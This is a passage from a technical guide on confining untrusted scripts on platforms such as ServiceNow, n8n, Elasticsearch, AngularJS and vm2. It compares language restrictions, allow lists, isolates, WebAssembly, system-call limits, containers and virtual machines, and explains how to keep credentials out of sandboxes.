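Some libraries may be marked "Sandbox enabled" even though nobody decided to expose them to the sandbox. In older releases, a single "Client callable" setting made a library available to both browsers and the sandbox. ServiceNow split this into two settings in the Xanadu release. According to ServiceNow, upgrading to the Australia release from Washington DC or earlier marks every "Client callable" library as "Sandbox enabled" too. This keeps old filters working, but it means sandboxed scripts can still call every library they could call before.

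The name of the box is misleading. Ticking it lets scripts in the sandbox call a library that runs outside the sandbox. In a discussion on ServiceNow's community site, one user welcomed the box as providing "a secure, restricted environment" for server code, and another correctly replied that it seemed to do "quite the opposite".

Browsers can also call some libraries directly, which is a separate route to record. ServiceNow's *Script includes* (2026) explains that administrators can make all such libraries private, so that guests can't use them. But a library can contain a function that overrides this setting and makes the library public, so administrators have to search the libraries' code for that function as well as check the setting. Five libraries, including one for resetting passwords, are public by default because public pages need them.

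The list should also record who wrote each library and whether the reviewer can read its code. Software vendors can mark a ServiceNow library as "Protected", which hides its code from customers. If sandboxed scripts can call a protected library, the customer has to ask the vendor what it does or remove that access.

### Finding what the libraries share with scripts

For each library, the reviewer lists every name that its code uses but doesn't define. In the toy example, `print_badge` uses `tools.tidy` and the printer. The reviewer then does the same for `tools.tidy` and everything it calls in turn. Many names on the list will be standard parts of the language. Reviewers tend to skip these because they seem fixed, but in CVE-2026-6875 the script changed functions at about that level.

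The reviewer has to check the code that runs when the server loads a library, as well as the functions that callers can use. ServiceNow's gadget was in the loading code, so a review that covered only callable functions, or only libraries that accept arguments, would have missed it.

The reviewer next checks whether a sandboxed script can reach and change each shared object. The script might assign a new value, redefine or delete a property, add one that hides the original, replace the object's prototype, or put another object under the same name. The reviewer tries each of these from inside the sandbox on a test copy, then checks from trusted code whether anything changed. An error message is not enough to show that an object is protected, because it shows only that one attempt failed.

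This work soon becomes too large to do by hand on a platform with hundreds of libraries, and researchers have built programs that search for gadgets automatically. Even a partial list is useful because most of the libraries may call the same helper, and protecting that helper does more good than reviewing many of those libraries.

### Separating or freezing the shared objects

The best repair is to give trusted libraries their own standard objects and helpers, which untrusted scripts can't reach. An attacker who changes the script's copy of a helper then affects only the script. Separate copies take more memory and loading time, which is why Rhino's developers offered sharing. A server can reduce this overhead by creating one private set for all trusted libraries, as long as no untrusted script ever runs with it.

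Separation fails if a library passes one of its own objects to the script. The script could follow that object's links back to the private set, as in the graph of the previous section. ServiceNow left a gap of this sort when it blocked the function-maker, because library functions still led to the function-maker. Libraries should therefore return only plain text, numbers or new copies of data. For example, a library that checks whether a user belongs to a group should return "yes" or "no", not the object that represents the group.

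If the libraries have to share objects with scripts, the platform should freeze those objects completely before any untrusted script runs. Many platforms add their own helpers to the standard objects at startup, so the freeze should come after the last of these additions. Freezing earlier would break the later additions and leave something open to change. The freeze has to cover the objects inside each object, the prototypes they inherit from, and the global names that refer to them.

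A full freeze can break customers' scripts that extend standard objects. Vendors will face pressure to make exceptions, and each exception needs the same review as a new shared helper. On a hosted platform, only the vendor can make these changes, so customers should ask the vendor which method it uses and how it tests for other ways of changing an object.

### Checking arguments and permissions

Even a library with private objects can be a confused deputy if it trusts callers' input. Tymshare's compiler accepted the name of any file, and a library that accepts the name of any table or any web address has the same fault. Where possible, the library should accept only a choice from a short fixed list, such as "my open requests" or "my team's requests", and its own code should determine which table to read.

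The library should also check the type of each argument, since n8n's check on property names failed when a value was not text. It should reject functions unless it needs them, because a caller may pass a function that only trusted code is allowed to run. If it accepts an object, it should copy the values it needs once, then check and use only the copies, because some languages let an object return one value when it is checked and another when it is used.

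Checks on arguments address the ordinary form of the confused deputy, which is probably more common in the libraries customers write themselves. They would not have stopped the ServiceNow escape, in which the dangerous call happened during loading and used a changed global object.

The library should also apply the caller's permissions, not just its own, when it reads data. ServiceNow's documentation for libraries that browsers can call recommends its `GlideRecordSecure` query functions instead of the standard `GlideRecord` ones. This is sensible advice for sandbox-enabled libraries too, because they may otherwise fetch rows that the guest could not have read directly and return them without breaking any sandbox rule.

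### Removing access that nobody needs

The quickest improvement is often to turn off sandbox access for libraries that don't need it. ServiceNow warns administrators, on the form where they set this access, to make a library available to the sandbox only if necessary. After CVE-2026-6875 became public, the security firm Arctic Wolf advised customers to disable non-essential sandbox-enabled libraries and to remove the setting from their own libraries unless they absolutely needed it. It added that this reduces the risk but does not replace the patch.

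It can be hard to find out which libraries scripts still need. A filter may run only at the end of the financial year, so a month of logs can miss it. An administrator can search saved filters, reports and pages for each library's name, remove access on a test copy, and run the important reports there. After the change goes live, someone should watch for errors from scripts that the search missed.

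Built-in functions need the same checks. ServiceNow's *Restrict access to GlideSystemUserSession scriptable API* (2025) describes two functions that display messages without sanitizing the text. Sandboxed scripts, including those from guests, can call both unless an administrator sets a property to `false`. Guests have no obvious need for either function, and unsanitized text can carry markup into a page.

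The list of sandbox-enabled libraries will probably grow as customers adopt Guarded Script, which ServiceNow says can still call them. If a script is too complex for the new language, ServiceNow's *Reviewing scripts incompatible with guarded script* suggests moving the logic into a library and ticking "Sandbox enabled".

This moves code from inside the sandbox to outside it. A customer who converts 50 old filters this way could end up with 50 new trusted libraries, written in a hurry to clear error messages. The reviewer should treat each one as new privileged code and ask its author to move only the part that Guarded Script can't handle. If a filter needs only the current user's department, its library should take no arguments and return only the department's name.

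## Replacing the scripting language with a smaller one

The attack on the name-badge library needed an assignment and a second statement. Nobody could have written it in a language that accepts only one expression at a time and cannot change the shared toolbox, but the library would still have had the same weakness.

Some vendors have therefore given untrusted scripts a smaller language. Its designers write a grammar that defines every form a script may take, and the server rejects any text that doesn't fit. Because the grammar is an allow list for syntax, the server also rejects any form the designers overlooked, and they probably learn of the omission from a customer complaint.

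The designers also need an allow list of objects and functions, because a short grammar does not limit which objects a script can reach. On the leave-request platform, a formula got from `request` to the code maker just by reading properties.

### What Guarded Script permits

ServiceNow added Guarded Script to its sandbox in Zurich Patch 9, one of the releases that fixed CVE-2026-6875. Guarded Script applies only to scripts that the server already treats as untrusted. The table lists the rules in ServiceNow's *Guarded script evaluator*.

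| Part of the language | Permitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a script | One simple expression or function call | Several statements |
| Values | Numbers, text, `true`, `false`, `null`, `undefined`, and lists | Variables that the script defines |
| Operators | `+`, `-`, `<`, `!==`, `&&`, `instanceof`, `typeof` | `=` and other assignments |
| Choices | `? :`, which picks one of two values | `if`, `switch` and loops |
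| Properties | A name after a dot, as in `a.b`, or a fixed position in a list, as in `a[0]` | Names in brackets that the script works out as it runs |
| Functions | Functions on ServiceNow's allow list, and sandbox-enabled libraries | New functions |

The rule on properties lets a checker read each property name directly from the script. The permitted syntax also excludes template literals, destructuring, spread syntax and the `with` statement, all of which got past n8n's checks.

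The allow list of functions is separate. ServiceNow's *JavaScript APIs supported by guarded script* lists methods from 22 of the company's classes and eight built-in JavaScript objects. Well over a hundred of these methods belong to one class and mostly calculate dates, such as the start of last quarter. The filter for tasks assigned to a user's own groups should still work, because the function that looks up those groups is on the list.

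Guarded Script permits only five methods of `GlideRecord`, the class that reads and changes table rows. These methods read values from a record or check that it is valid. The older evaluator blocks six of the class's methods and permits the rest. Guarded Script also permits functions that inspect an object's properties but none that redefine them, which blocks the freeze bypass in CVE-2026-6875.

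Parts of the list are still worth checking. It includes a function that reads system properties, although the older evaluator blocks a similar one. ServiceNow may filter what the function returns, which an administrator can check by calling it on a test copy while logged out. A few other functions switch debugging on or off. Some functions accept a property's name as text, which caused problems for n8n. Customers should ask ServiceNow whether the evaluator applies its rules to those names too.

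### ServiceNow's example of a rewrite

ServiceNow's documentation works through a script that decides which companies to offer in a list. In words, the script has three statements:

```
1.  Set the condition to "is a customer".
2.  If the relationship is with a partner,
    change the condition to "is a partner".
3.  Return the condition, and leave out the company
    that the relationship starts from.
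```

Guarded Script rejects this because it defines a variable, changes it, uses `if` and has more than one statement. ServiceNow's solution is to move all three statements into a library, tick "Sandbox enabled" and leave a single call in the filter:

```
new MyAppUtils().getAccountToFilter(current)
```

The filter should return the same companies as before, but the logic now runs outside the sandbox. The call also passes the library the whole of `current`, the record in use, when the library needs only two values from it. ServiceNow's second example, which chooses a date based on a record's priority, is the better pattern to copy because its call passes only the priority.

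The two scripts may not have needed a library. Each chooses once between two values, which `? :` can do. In the date example, both values come from functions on the allow list, so the whole script could in principle have run inside the sandbox.

The comparison may cause difficulty because ServiceNow lists `!==` as a permitted operator but not `==`. In JavaScript, `==` converts values before comparing them and `!==` does not, so a field containing "partner" may not match the word "partner" until the script converts the field to plain text. An administrator can test a rewritten script on the "Scripts - Background" page by ticking "Execute in sandbox?". This is worth a few minutes because the company doesn't need another trusted library for a script that stays a single expression.

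### Moving an instance to Guarded Script

Once an instance has the new rules, they apply to guests immediately. For logged-in users, the starting point depends on the type of instance.

| Instance | Incompatible scripts from guests | Incompatible scripts from logged-in users |
|---|---|---|
| New | The server rejects them at once | The server rejects them at once |
| Upgraded, hosted by ServiceNow | The server rejects them at once | The server phases in the rules, moving to the next phase every two weeks |
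| Upgraded, self-hosted | The server rejects them at once | The server only records them until an administrator starts the next phase |

Guests get no trial period and no automatic exemptions, so a public page that depends on an incompatible script can break on the day of the upgrade. Before upgrading the live system, an administrator should upgrade a test copy and start by checking its public pages while logged out.

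In phase 1, detection, logged-in users' scripts keep working, and the server records those with incompatible syntax. To help an administrator find the source, each record includes the page that sent the script, how many times the script ran and the chain of calls that led to it. At the end of the phase, the server exempts the recorded scripts, which continue to run in the older evaluator.

**Phase 2, syntax enforcement.** The server rejects scripts with incompatible syntax unless they have an exemption. It also starts recording scripts that have acceptable syntax but call functions outside the allow list. These scripts still run, and they get their own exemptions when the phase ends.

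**Phase 3, full enforcement.** The server rejects scripts that break either set of rules. Administrators have to create any further exemptions by hand.

A hosted instance with the default settings therefore reaches full enforcement after four weeks, but each kind of incompatibility has only a two-week window for an automatic exemption. A script that runs once a quarter has about a 15% chance of running in that window, and one that runs once a year about a 4% chance. An administrator who runs the year-end reports during phase 1 should run them again during phase 2, because the first run won't reveal forbidden function calls.

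Searching the instance's stored scripts can find some of the others. In *Proactively finding Guarded Script violations before the phases begin?*, a post on ServiceNow's community site, a customer suggests looking for signs such as `var`, `if(` and semicolons. The customer adds that, according to ServiceNow's support article, no such search can be complete, because some scripts exist only when a request arrives, for example inside a web address. A search will also flag harmless scripts, but it gives the administrator a starting point.

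Hosted customers can lengthen the phases or set the duration to `-1` to pause them. A company with many custom filters could reasonably stay in phase 1 until after a quarter's end. During that time, logged-in users' scripts would still go to the older evaluator, with any flaws it still has, while guests' scripts would remain under the new rules.

After an upgrade, a self-hosted instance stays in phase 1 until someone advances it. Administrators should do this with the methods in ServiceNow's `GlideGuardedScript` library, because changing the phase number directly skips the step that creates exemptions, and scripts that used to work could then fail without warning.

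Update sets, the packages administrators use to move changes between instances, do not include exemptions. Someone has to export the exemptions from the test instance and import them into the live one. Otherwise, the live instance may reject scripts that worked in testing. The error log records each rejection under the name "KittyScript".

### What the smaller language leaves exposed

A guest limited to one function call can still call a trusted library and choose its arguments. Guarded Script makes it hard to tamper with what a library uses, but checks on the library's arguments and permissions matter as much as before.

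Exemptions keep the older evaluator in service, but each one covers only scripts that ServiceNow reduces to the same general form and that come from the same type of user, logged in or guest. For example, one exemption can cover a date function called with either 7 or 30 days, but an attacker can't use that exemption to run a completely different script.

Only a number varies in ServiceNow's example, and the documentation does not explain whether text inside a script can vary too. If it can, an exemption for a script that passes text to a library may cover any text an attacker chooses. Administrators should test this for each exemption, starting with any created for guests. They should also delete an exemption once they have rewritten the script it covers.

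Searchlight Cyber expects Guarded Script to make future escapes "much less likely", which is sensible because the firm's own escape needed several statements. But installing a release with Guarded Script was not enough to keep guests in the sandbox. The releases affected by CVE-2026-6876, the August escape that guests could use, include early builds of Zurich Patch 9, which already had Guarded Script. This is not evidence that someone escaped the new language, because Lutra Security's record does not give the cause, and the flaw may have been in a library, in another evaluator or in Guarded Script itself.

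Restricting the scripting language doesn't protect parts of the platform that don't use it. The Hacker News lists CVE-2026-74820, a flaw from the same August advisory that could let guests run commands directly on the instance's database. The flaw was in the code that sorts query results, so no restriction on scripts would have stopped it.

A setting can also turn Guarded Script off and send every untrusted script to the older evaluator. ServiceNow warns against doing this on live instances. An auditor should check the setting, the current phase and the list of exemptions before accepting that an instance uses Guarded Script.

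### Elasticsearch gives up on Groovy

Elastic faced a similar choice in 2015 with its search engine, Elasticsearch. Users could send scripts with their requests, for instance to change how it ranked results. They wrote these scripts in Groovy, a general-purpose language related to Java, and Elasticsearch ran them in a sandbox.

On 11 February 2015, Kluge (2015) announced in *Elasticsearch vulnerability CVE-2015-1427* that scripts could escape the Groovy sandbox and run commands on the host with the privileges of the Elasticsearch process. To fix this, versions 1.3.8 and 1.4.3 disabled by default both the Groovy sandbox and the ability to send Groovy scripts in requests.

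Elastic called this "a blow to Elasticsearch". After talking to Groovy's developers, it had concluded that the language was "too dynamic to be properly contained by a sandbox". Users with access to the servers that held data could still save Groovy scripts as files on each one. The only language still available in requests by default was Lucene Expressions, which handled only numeric fields and had no loops.

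Elastic first considered extending Lucene Expressions, but built a new language, Painless, for Elasticsearch 5.0. Conradson recalls in *Painless* that the idea seemed crazy at first, with so many languages already in existence. Elastic went ahead because a language is very hard to secure for remote use unless its designers planned for that from the start.

Painless has much more syntax than Guarded Script. Elastic's *Painless Syntax* describes loops, functions and even short unnamed functions that can be passed to other functions. Its protection comes mainly from an allow list of individual methods and fields. A Painless script cannot call Java's function for loading a class by name, for example. According to Elastic's *Painless scripting language*, a script that uses anything off the list fails to compile, so it never runs.

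Elastic's *Scripting and security in Painless* promises that users "won't get compromised" when using the language, which is more than any sandbox can guarantee. Elasticsearch supplements the language's allow list with operating-system controls that stop it from starting other programs. Operators can also limit where scripts may run. For one type of data summary, they can allow only scripts that exactly match a list, which is stricter than any small language.

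A script with restricted access can still crash a server. In 2023 Elastic fixed a flaw, CVE-2023-46673, that let a malformed script do this to Elasticsearch. This was far less serious than the Groovy escape because an attacker needed an account and could not use the flaw to read or change data.

### AngularJS removes its sandbox

AngularJS, a Google framework for building web pages, had a small expression language long before ServiceNow did. Veracode, a security firm, describes the language as a limited subset of JavaScript. Expressions could choose between two values but could not loop, declare functions or directly access global names.

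Google's *AngularJS expression sandbox bypass* traces a series of public escapes by researchers, from one that the developers blocked in version 1.2.0 to another that they blocked in 1.5.0. The sandbox's small grammar still allowed the first escape, which needed only a few property reads and function calls to get from an ordinary object to JavaScript's `Function` constructor.

Google did not count these escapes as vulnerabilities, because it had never meant the sandbox to be a security feature. Developers kept relying on it for security, and the AngularJS team gave this as its reason for removing the sandbox in version 1.6. *Angular 1.6 (2016)*, which announced the change, adds that removing the sandbox would make the framework smaller, faster and easier to maintain. The announcement also tells developers to treat expressions as code and never build them from users' input.

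That advice suits AngularJS, where a site's own developers normally write the expressions and the code runs in a visitor's browser. ServiceNow could not follow it without removing a feature its customers use, because its filters are meant to carry scripts from the browser to the server.

The package angular-expressions, which lets other programs use AngularJS's language, had a flaw that allowed remote code execution if a program compiled text from a user. On a server, the attacker's code could run on the host with the program's privileges. The attack again used objects' links to their constructors. For programs that could not upgrade, the advisory suggested accepting only certain characters in the user's text, which amounts to making the language smaller still.

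### Choosing how small to go

Some languages are small by design, such as Google's Common Expression Language (CEL). Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, uses CEL for some of its rules. A CEL expression calculates a result from the values it receives. It cannot assign variables or loop indefinitely, and it can call only the functions that the surrounding program provides. Those functions need the same review as ServiceNow's libraries.

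| Language | Loops and variables | Main limit on what scripts can reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groovy in Elasticsearch | Yes | A sandbox around an existing language | Elastic switched it off by default after an escape |
| Lucene Expressions | No loops | Numeric fields only | Remained available, but too limited for many users |
| Painless | Yes | An allow list of methods and fields | Replaced Groovy as the default |
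| AngularJS expressions | No loops | A sandbox that its developers repaired repeatedly | The developers removed the sandbox |
| Guarded Script | No | An allow list of functions, plus callable libraries | ServiceNow is phasing it in |

Elastic had to design and maintain a whole language, Painless, and its users had to learn it, though its resemblance to Groovy helped. The benefit is that even a long script can stay inside the restrictions. Guarded Script lets ServiceNow's customers keep a familiar notation, but they will move many scripts that need more than one expression into libraries with far more power. A very small language can therefore leave a platform with more unrestricted code than a slightly larger one would.

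The designers of a platform still in development could collect the scripts that users want to write and see which features most of the scripts need. If nearly all of them compare a few fields and pick a result, an expression language is enough. If many need to go through a list, adding a loop with a fixed limit is probably safer than having every customer write a trusted library to do this.

An established platform has less freedom because its customers already have scripts. ServiceNow has not published how many scripts its change affects, and the number will differ widely between companies. An administrator can estimate the work from the list of incompatible scripts, which groups together those that differ only in details such as a number of days. For each entry, the administrator has to find the script, decide whether one expression can replace it, test the replacement, review any new library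 and remove the exemption. Scripts that guests send should come first, followed by those that many users run. If nobody has used a script in years, deleting it may be the easiest fix.

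## Moving the interpreter out of the server process

Analysts who clean up data in Python need loops, functions and libraries, so their company can't limit them to single expressions. A language that rich has so many paths between objects that the operator should expect someone to get past the sandbox's rules. The operator can still control what an attacker can reach after that.

A language layer examines the script and applies rules about syntax, objects and callable functions. An outer boundary, such as a container, confines the running program whatever the script contains. To judge an outer boundary, a reviewer assumes that the script can already run anything its interpreter can, then lists the files, credentials, networks and other users' data the script could reach.

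### One n8n flaw with two outcomes

CVE-2026-0863 is the Python escape that Nehorai built partly from the object references inside error messages. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026), any logged-in user with basic permissions could use it to run unrestricted Python from a Code node. n8n applied the same language layer in both task runner modes, so the same script escaped it in both.

In internal mode, where the runner shares n8n's operating-system account, the attacker could take over the whole instance. In external mode, the runner works in a sidecar, a separate container next to n8n's. The escaped script stayed in that container, and an attacker needed a second flaw to reach the host.

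The internal runner was already a separate process, but this did not help because it ran under the same account as n8n, and the operating system grants access to files largely by account. n8n now calls this mode "insecure by design".

The published scores don't reflect the difference between the modes, because neither JFrog (8.5) nor NVD (9.9) scored external mode separately. The two disagreed only about how complex the attack was. GCVE's record may also mislead operators by naming n8n's official Docker image as an example of external mode. n8n's settings reference lists internal mode as the default, and external mode needs a second container built from a different image. An operator who runs only the main image has a container around n8n but no comparable barrier between n8n and its users' scripts. The fixed versions are 1.123.14, 2.3.5 and 2.4.2.

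In external mode, n8n acts as a broker. A runner in the sidecar connects to it, picks up a task, runs the code and sends back the result. By default, a launcher stops the runner after 15 seconds without work and starts it again when a task arrives. The sidecar's version must match n8n's. If an installation uses several n8n workers, each worker needs its own sidecar.

A sidecar protects n8n better than it protects users from one another. OSV's *CVE-2026-27495* (2026) warns that in external mode, an attacker who escapes the JavaScript runner may still reach or affect other tasks. Starting a fresh container for each task would largely prevent this, but every task would have to wait for its container to start.

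n8n's *Harden task runners* recommends several further limits on the sidecar. The operator can use an image without a command shell or package manager, run it under the unprivileged `nobody` account, and make its files read-only apart from a small temporary directory. A Linux security profile can also stop scripts from reading the environment variables of the container's processes, which may contain credentials.

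n8n 3.0, now in early access, requires a Docker-based installation, which should make it easier to add a sidecar. It still supports internal mode but logs a warning at startup. Operators should check the logs even after they choose external mode. In *Internal "JS Task Runner" spawns despite N8N_RUNNERS_MODE=external in v2.0.3*, a post on n8n's community forum, a user reported that the internal runner still started and took tasks meant for the external one.

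### Wrappers in the same interpreter: vm2

The weakest arrangement runs the untrusted script in the server process and wraps the objects that pass between the script and the application. vm2, an open source library, does this for Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript on servers. Its wrappers have to stop the script from following any object's links back to the application.

The Hacker News (2026) lists seven vm2 escapes with CVE numbers from 2022 and 2023. After the last of them, in July 2023, maintainer Patrik Simek announced the end of the project. Developers whose applications depended on vm2 could then expect no more fixes. The project resumed in late 2025, and its security page now lists the 3.x versions as actively maintained.

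More escapes followed in 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-22709 Detail* describes one that vm2 fixed in version 3.10.2. vm2 had checked the functions that a script attached to the sandbox's own promises (objects that stand for results that have not arrived yet), but not those attached to the application's promises. OSV's *CVE-2026-26956*, published on 4 May 2026, describes an escape from version 3.10.4 that let a script run commands on the host without any help from the application, but only on Node.js 25. Averlon's *CVE-2026-24118* lists another escape, fixed in version 3.11.0.

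vm2 is therefore a maintained library again, but its record is a poor basis for trusting it with strangers' code. An application that stopped updating after the January repair remained open to at least one later escape. Since an escaped script has the application's own privileges, an operator who still needs vm2 should run the whole arrangement inside a container or virtual machine that holds no important credentials.

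Running scripts inside the server process is attractive because it is fast. Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives* puts running a line of Python inside an existing process at about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with 30 milliseconds for starting a new Python process. Pydantic sells a sandbox, so its choice of comparisons may favour that product, but it publishes its method. Scripts in the same process can also use platform data without copying it.

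### Frozen built-ins and separate engine instances

Hardened JavaScript (SES) freezes the language's built-in objects before any untrusted script runs. It then gives each script its own set of global names, limited to what the platform supplies. This prevents the tampering with shared built-ins that was used to exploit ServiceNow's CVE-2026-6875, provided the platform also freezes its own helpers. Most of the start-up work happens once, and memory use stays low because scripts share the frozen objects.

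The script still runs in the server process. If it gets past the freeze, or the platform gives it an object with too much power, the attacker can reach the server's memory and credentials. Even a script that stays within the sandbox's rules can stall the server with an endless loop.

A separate engine instance has its own objects and memory, so there is much less to freeze. n8n now runs expressions this way, in V8 isolates. According to Cloudflare's *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory. The company estimates that a typical container takes about 100 times as long to start and uses 10 to 100 times as much memory.

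An attacker who breaks the language layer inside an isolate controls only that isolate and can call only the functions the platform has connected to it. However, isolates can share a process with the server, and VentureBeat reports that Cloudflare's can run on the same thread as the request that created them. A flaw in V8 could therefore give the attacker direct access to the server's memory. The platform also has to copy data into the isolate or provide functions that fetch it, and each of those functions needs the same review as a trusted library.

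External runners also need some upkeep. *PSA*, another post on n8n's forum, reports that they crashed on startup after n8n 2.8.0 moved to a new version of Node.js in February 2026, so Code nodes timed out. The sidecar's add-on for creating isolates had been built for the old version and would not load. A partial fix on 6 March covered the main n8n image but not the sidecar. An operator who switched to internal mode to get workflows running again would have given up the stronger boundary.

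### Python in WebAssembly

WebAssembly is an instruction format that lets programs written in many languages run inside a browser or another host program. A WebAssembly program has its own memory and can call only the functions its host provides, so the strength of its isolation depends on those functions.

Pydantic tested a version of Python built for WASI, a standard set of host functions for running WebAssembly outside browsers. Scripts could access only the directories and environment variables that the host listed, and could not open network connections or start programs. Starting a new sandbox took 16 milliseconds if Pydantic had compiled the module in advance, and about 340 milliseconds otherwise. Many Python libraries work, though those with parts written in C need a special build. The sandbox runs inside the application's process, so a flaw in the WebAssembly engine could expose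 the application.

Pyodide also runs Python in WebAssembly, but its makers designed it for web pages. Python code in a page needs to control buttons and text, so Pyodide includes a bridge to JavaScript. A browser confines that JavaScript, but Node.js doesn't by default, so a script that uses the bridge there may be able to open files and run programs on the host.

Grist, a spreadsheet program with Python formulas, offered Pyodide on Node.js as one of its sandboxes. *Cellbreak* (Tokarev, 2026), written for Cyera, describes three routes from a formula to the host. Grist had blocked some of Python's functions, but formulas could still reach them through links between objects or use Pyodide's connection to the surrounding runtime. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24002* (2026) states that Pyodide on Node.js "does not have a useful sandbox barrier". If the operator had chosen this sandbox, opening a malicious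 document was enough to trigger the flaw.

Tokarev reported the problem on 30 December 2025, and Grist released version 1.7.9 on 20 January. That version runs Pyodide under Deno, a JavaScript runtime that blocks access to files, networks and other programs unless the operator grants it. Operators can bypass Deno with a setting, but this brings the risk back. Tokarev also warns that an escape from a hosted spreadsheet service could expose many customers, but Grist's own hosted service uses gVisor, a stronger sandbox that Grist had long recommended for production.

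Deno does not protect the JavaScript that runs inside it alongside Pyodide. Pydantic's tests used `mcp-run-python`, a tool that lets AI models run Python in Pyodide under Deno. NVD's *CVE-2026-25905 Detail* says that Python code could change the surrounding JavaScript and take over the tool's server, for example to interfere with the tools a model uses. OSV's *GHSA-pfv4-wmph-5gc6* (2026) attributes this to unrestricted access to the bridge between Python and JavaScript. It scores the flaw 5.8, well below Grist's 9.1, probably in part because Deno still separated the server from the host. The project is archived and unlikely to receive a fix.

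n8n had a Pyodide escape as well, CVE-2025-68668, which The Hacker News lists with a score of 9.9. n8n has since replaced Pyodide with ordinary Python in task runners. This forced users to convert old Code nodes by hand, and one contributor to *Upgrade path when moving from Pyodide to Python Native* wished that n8n had let both versions run side by side for a while. CVE-2026-0863 then appeared in the replacement. Ordinary Python had not made the language layer safe, but the sidecar limited the damage when it failed.

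### Limiting what a process can ask for

A process must make system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. Two Linux features can limit what a process does. Seccomp can block whole categories of system calls, and Landlock can restrict the process to certain directories and network ports.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that combines the two to confine code from AI agents, without needing administrator rights. On the test machine, it added about 5 milliseconds to a program's start, and the container software Docker took 44 times as long to run the same trivial command. A database ran at almost its normal speed under Sandlock. The tool does not start on kernels that lack the controls it needs, which is safer than running with weaker ones without telling the operator.

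An attacker who breaks the language layer here controls one process, which can use only the files and connections that the rules allow. In ten tests, Sandlock allowed or blocked each action as its rules required, but the tests covered expected behaviour, not attacks by a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws out of scope and recommend a small virtual machine when hostile customers share a computer.

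A pipe carries only bytes, so a script behind this boundary can receive data through it without getting references to the server's objects. Sandlock can also inspect network traffic. In its test, this added about 35 microseconds to each round trip, which is negligible next to a call to an AI service that may take a second or more.

### Containers and small virtual machines

A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, accounts and networks, but the processes still share the host's kernel. An attacker who breaks the language layer gains access to the container's contents and can try to exploit the kernel to get out. Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, argue that most container escapes involve a kernel flaw. They sell a rival product based on virtual machines, but the risk from a shared kernel is widely accepted.

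gVisor reduces this risk by handling most of a container's system calls in a kernel program of its own. Moore and Zenla object that the host's kernel and file system are still partly exposed. A virtual machine goes further by giving the script a complete kernel of its own. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break the hypervisor, the software that divides the hardware between machines.

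Firecracker is a widely used program for running small virtual machines. Browserbase gives Firecracker's start-up time as about 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 MiB of memory overhead on the host for each machine. The overhead figure excludes the memory used inside the machine, which is usually much larger. *Nanvix* (2026) reports a higher median start-up time of 1,055 milliseconds for a fresh Firecracker machine, because its test also counted setting up the network and waiting for a small web server to answer. Starting from a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that has already booted, cut this to 69 milliseconds. In the same test, gVisor took 161 milliseconds and an ordinary process took 3.3 milliseconds.

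Very small virtual machines can be faster still. *Unlocking True Elasticity for the Cloud-Native Era with Dandelion* (2025) measured 9.1 milliseconds for a WebAssembly program inside one. These machines lack most of what a normal Linux program needs, so they suit code that a vendor can build specially for them.

Virtual machines also need suitable hardware. Most cloud servers are already virtual machines, and some don't let customers run another virtual machine inside them. According to Moore and Zenla, Amazon's physical servers cost more than $4 an hour, while its smallest virtual ones cost less than a cent.

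These tests mostly ran tiny programs. For data analysis, loading libraries can take much longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed the startup of a container that held three large Python libraries and had to be downloaded first. It took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the libraries' part of the image. Importing one of these libraries from disk took 1.0 to 7.3 seconds, depending on the library and whether Python had compiled it in advance. Restoring a snapshot with the library already loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

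An operator worried about delay may therefore save more time by using prepared snapshots than by weakening the boundary. The snapshot should contain no user data or credentials, because every copy would start with them.

The table compares the options. The times come from different machines and tests, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Option | What an attacker holds after breaking the language layer | Time to start | Extra memory | How scripts get platform data |
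|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrappers in the same interpreter | The server process and its credentials | About 0.1 ms for plain Python | Very little | Directly |
| Hardened JavaScript | The server process, if the freeze fails | Mostly a one-time cost | Little | Through objects the platform supplies |
| Separate engine instance | The instance and its connected functions | A few ms | A few MB | Copies or connected functions |
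| Python in WebAssembly, with WASI | The WebAssembly program and its host functions | 16 ms, compiled in advance | A Python interpreter | Listed directories or host functions |
| Process with system-call limits | The process, its permitted files and connections | About 5 ms on top of the program's own start | Little beyond the program itself | Pipes or messages |
| Container | The container, with the host's kernel exposed | 195 ms in Pydantic's test | 10 to 100 times an isolate's, by Cloudflare's estimate | Messages or shared directories |
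| Small virtual machine | The machine and its own kernel | 69 ms from a snapshot, 125 to 1,055 ms fresh | Under 5 MiB on the host, plus the machine's own memory | Messages or attached disks |

A company can also rent sandboxes from an outside service. Pydantic measured about 1.5 seconds to create one and run a line of code, then 40 milliseconds for each further command. A script that escaped the sandbox would reach the provider's machines rather than the company's, but the company has to send its scripts and their data outside its network.

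### Credentials inside the boundary

Suppose the leave-request platform runs every manager's script in a fresh virtual machine. The scripts need to look up team members, so the platform puts the database password in each machine. A hostile script can use the password to read everyone's salary without escaping its virtual machine.

A broad data interface causes the same problem even if no password is involved. If ServiceNow moved its interpreter into a virtual machine but connected it to the same platform functions, an escape like CVE-2026-6875 could still expose the tables.

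The server should therefore decide what a script may see before the script starts. It can run the database query itself with the author's permissions and pass in only the rows and columns the script needs. For a leave calculation, those might be a start date and the number of days already taken. This takes more design work than handing over a database connection, and some scripts will need changes because they fetch data while they run.

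When a script needs to use another system, the server can keep the credential and make the request on the script's behalf. To avoid becoming a confused deputy, the server should accept only specific requests, such as "create a calendar entry for this employee". For systems that need a direct connection, the operator can issue a credential that covers one task and expires soon after.

n8n's sidecar needs the same attention. Its environment contains the shared secret that runners use to connect to the broker, and operators sometimes add other variables for their scripts. An attacker with the shared secret might be able to pose as a runner and receive other people's tasks. The operator should keep other credentials out of the container and let only the sidecar connect to the broker.

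Network rules limit what an attacker can do with anything that remains. Many cloud machines can request temporary credentials from an internal address, which a sandbox rarely needs to reach. n8n has an optional block list for this and other internal addresses. But code that has escaped into the sidecar can send requests without going through n8n, so the container needs its own network rule.

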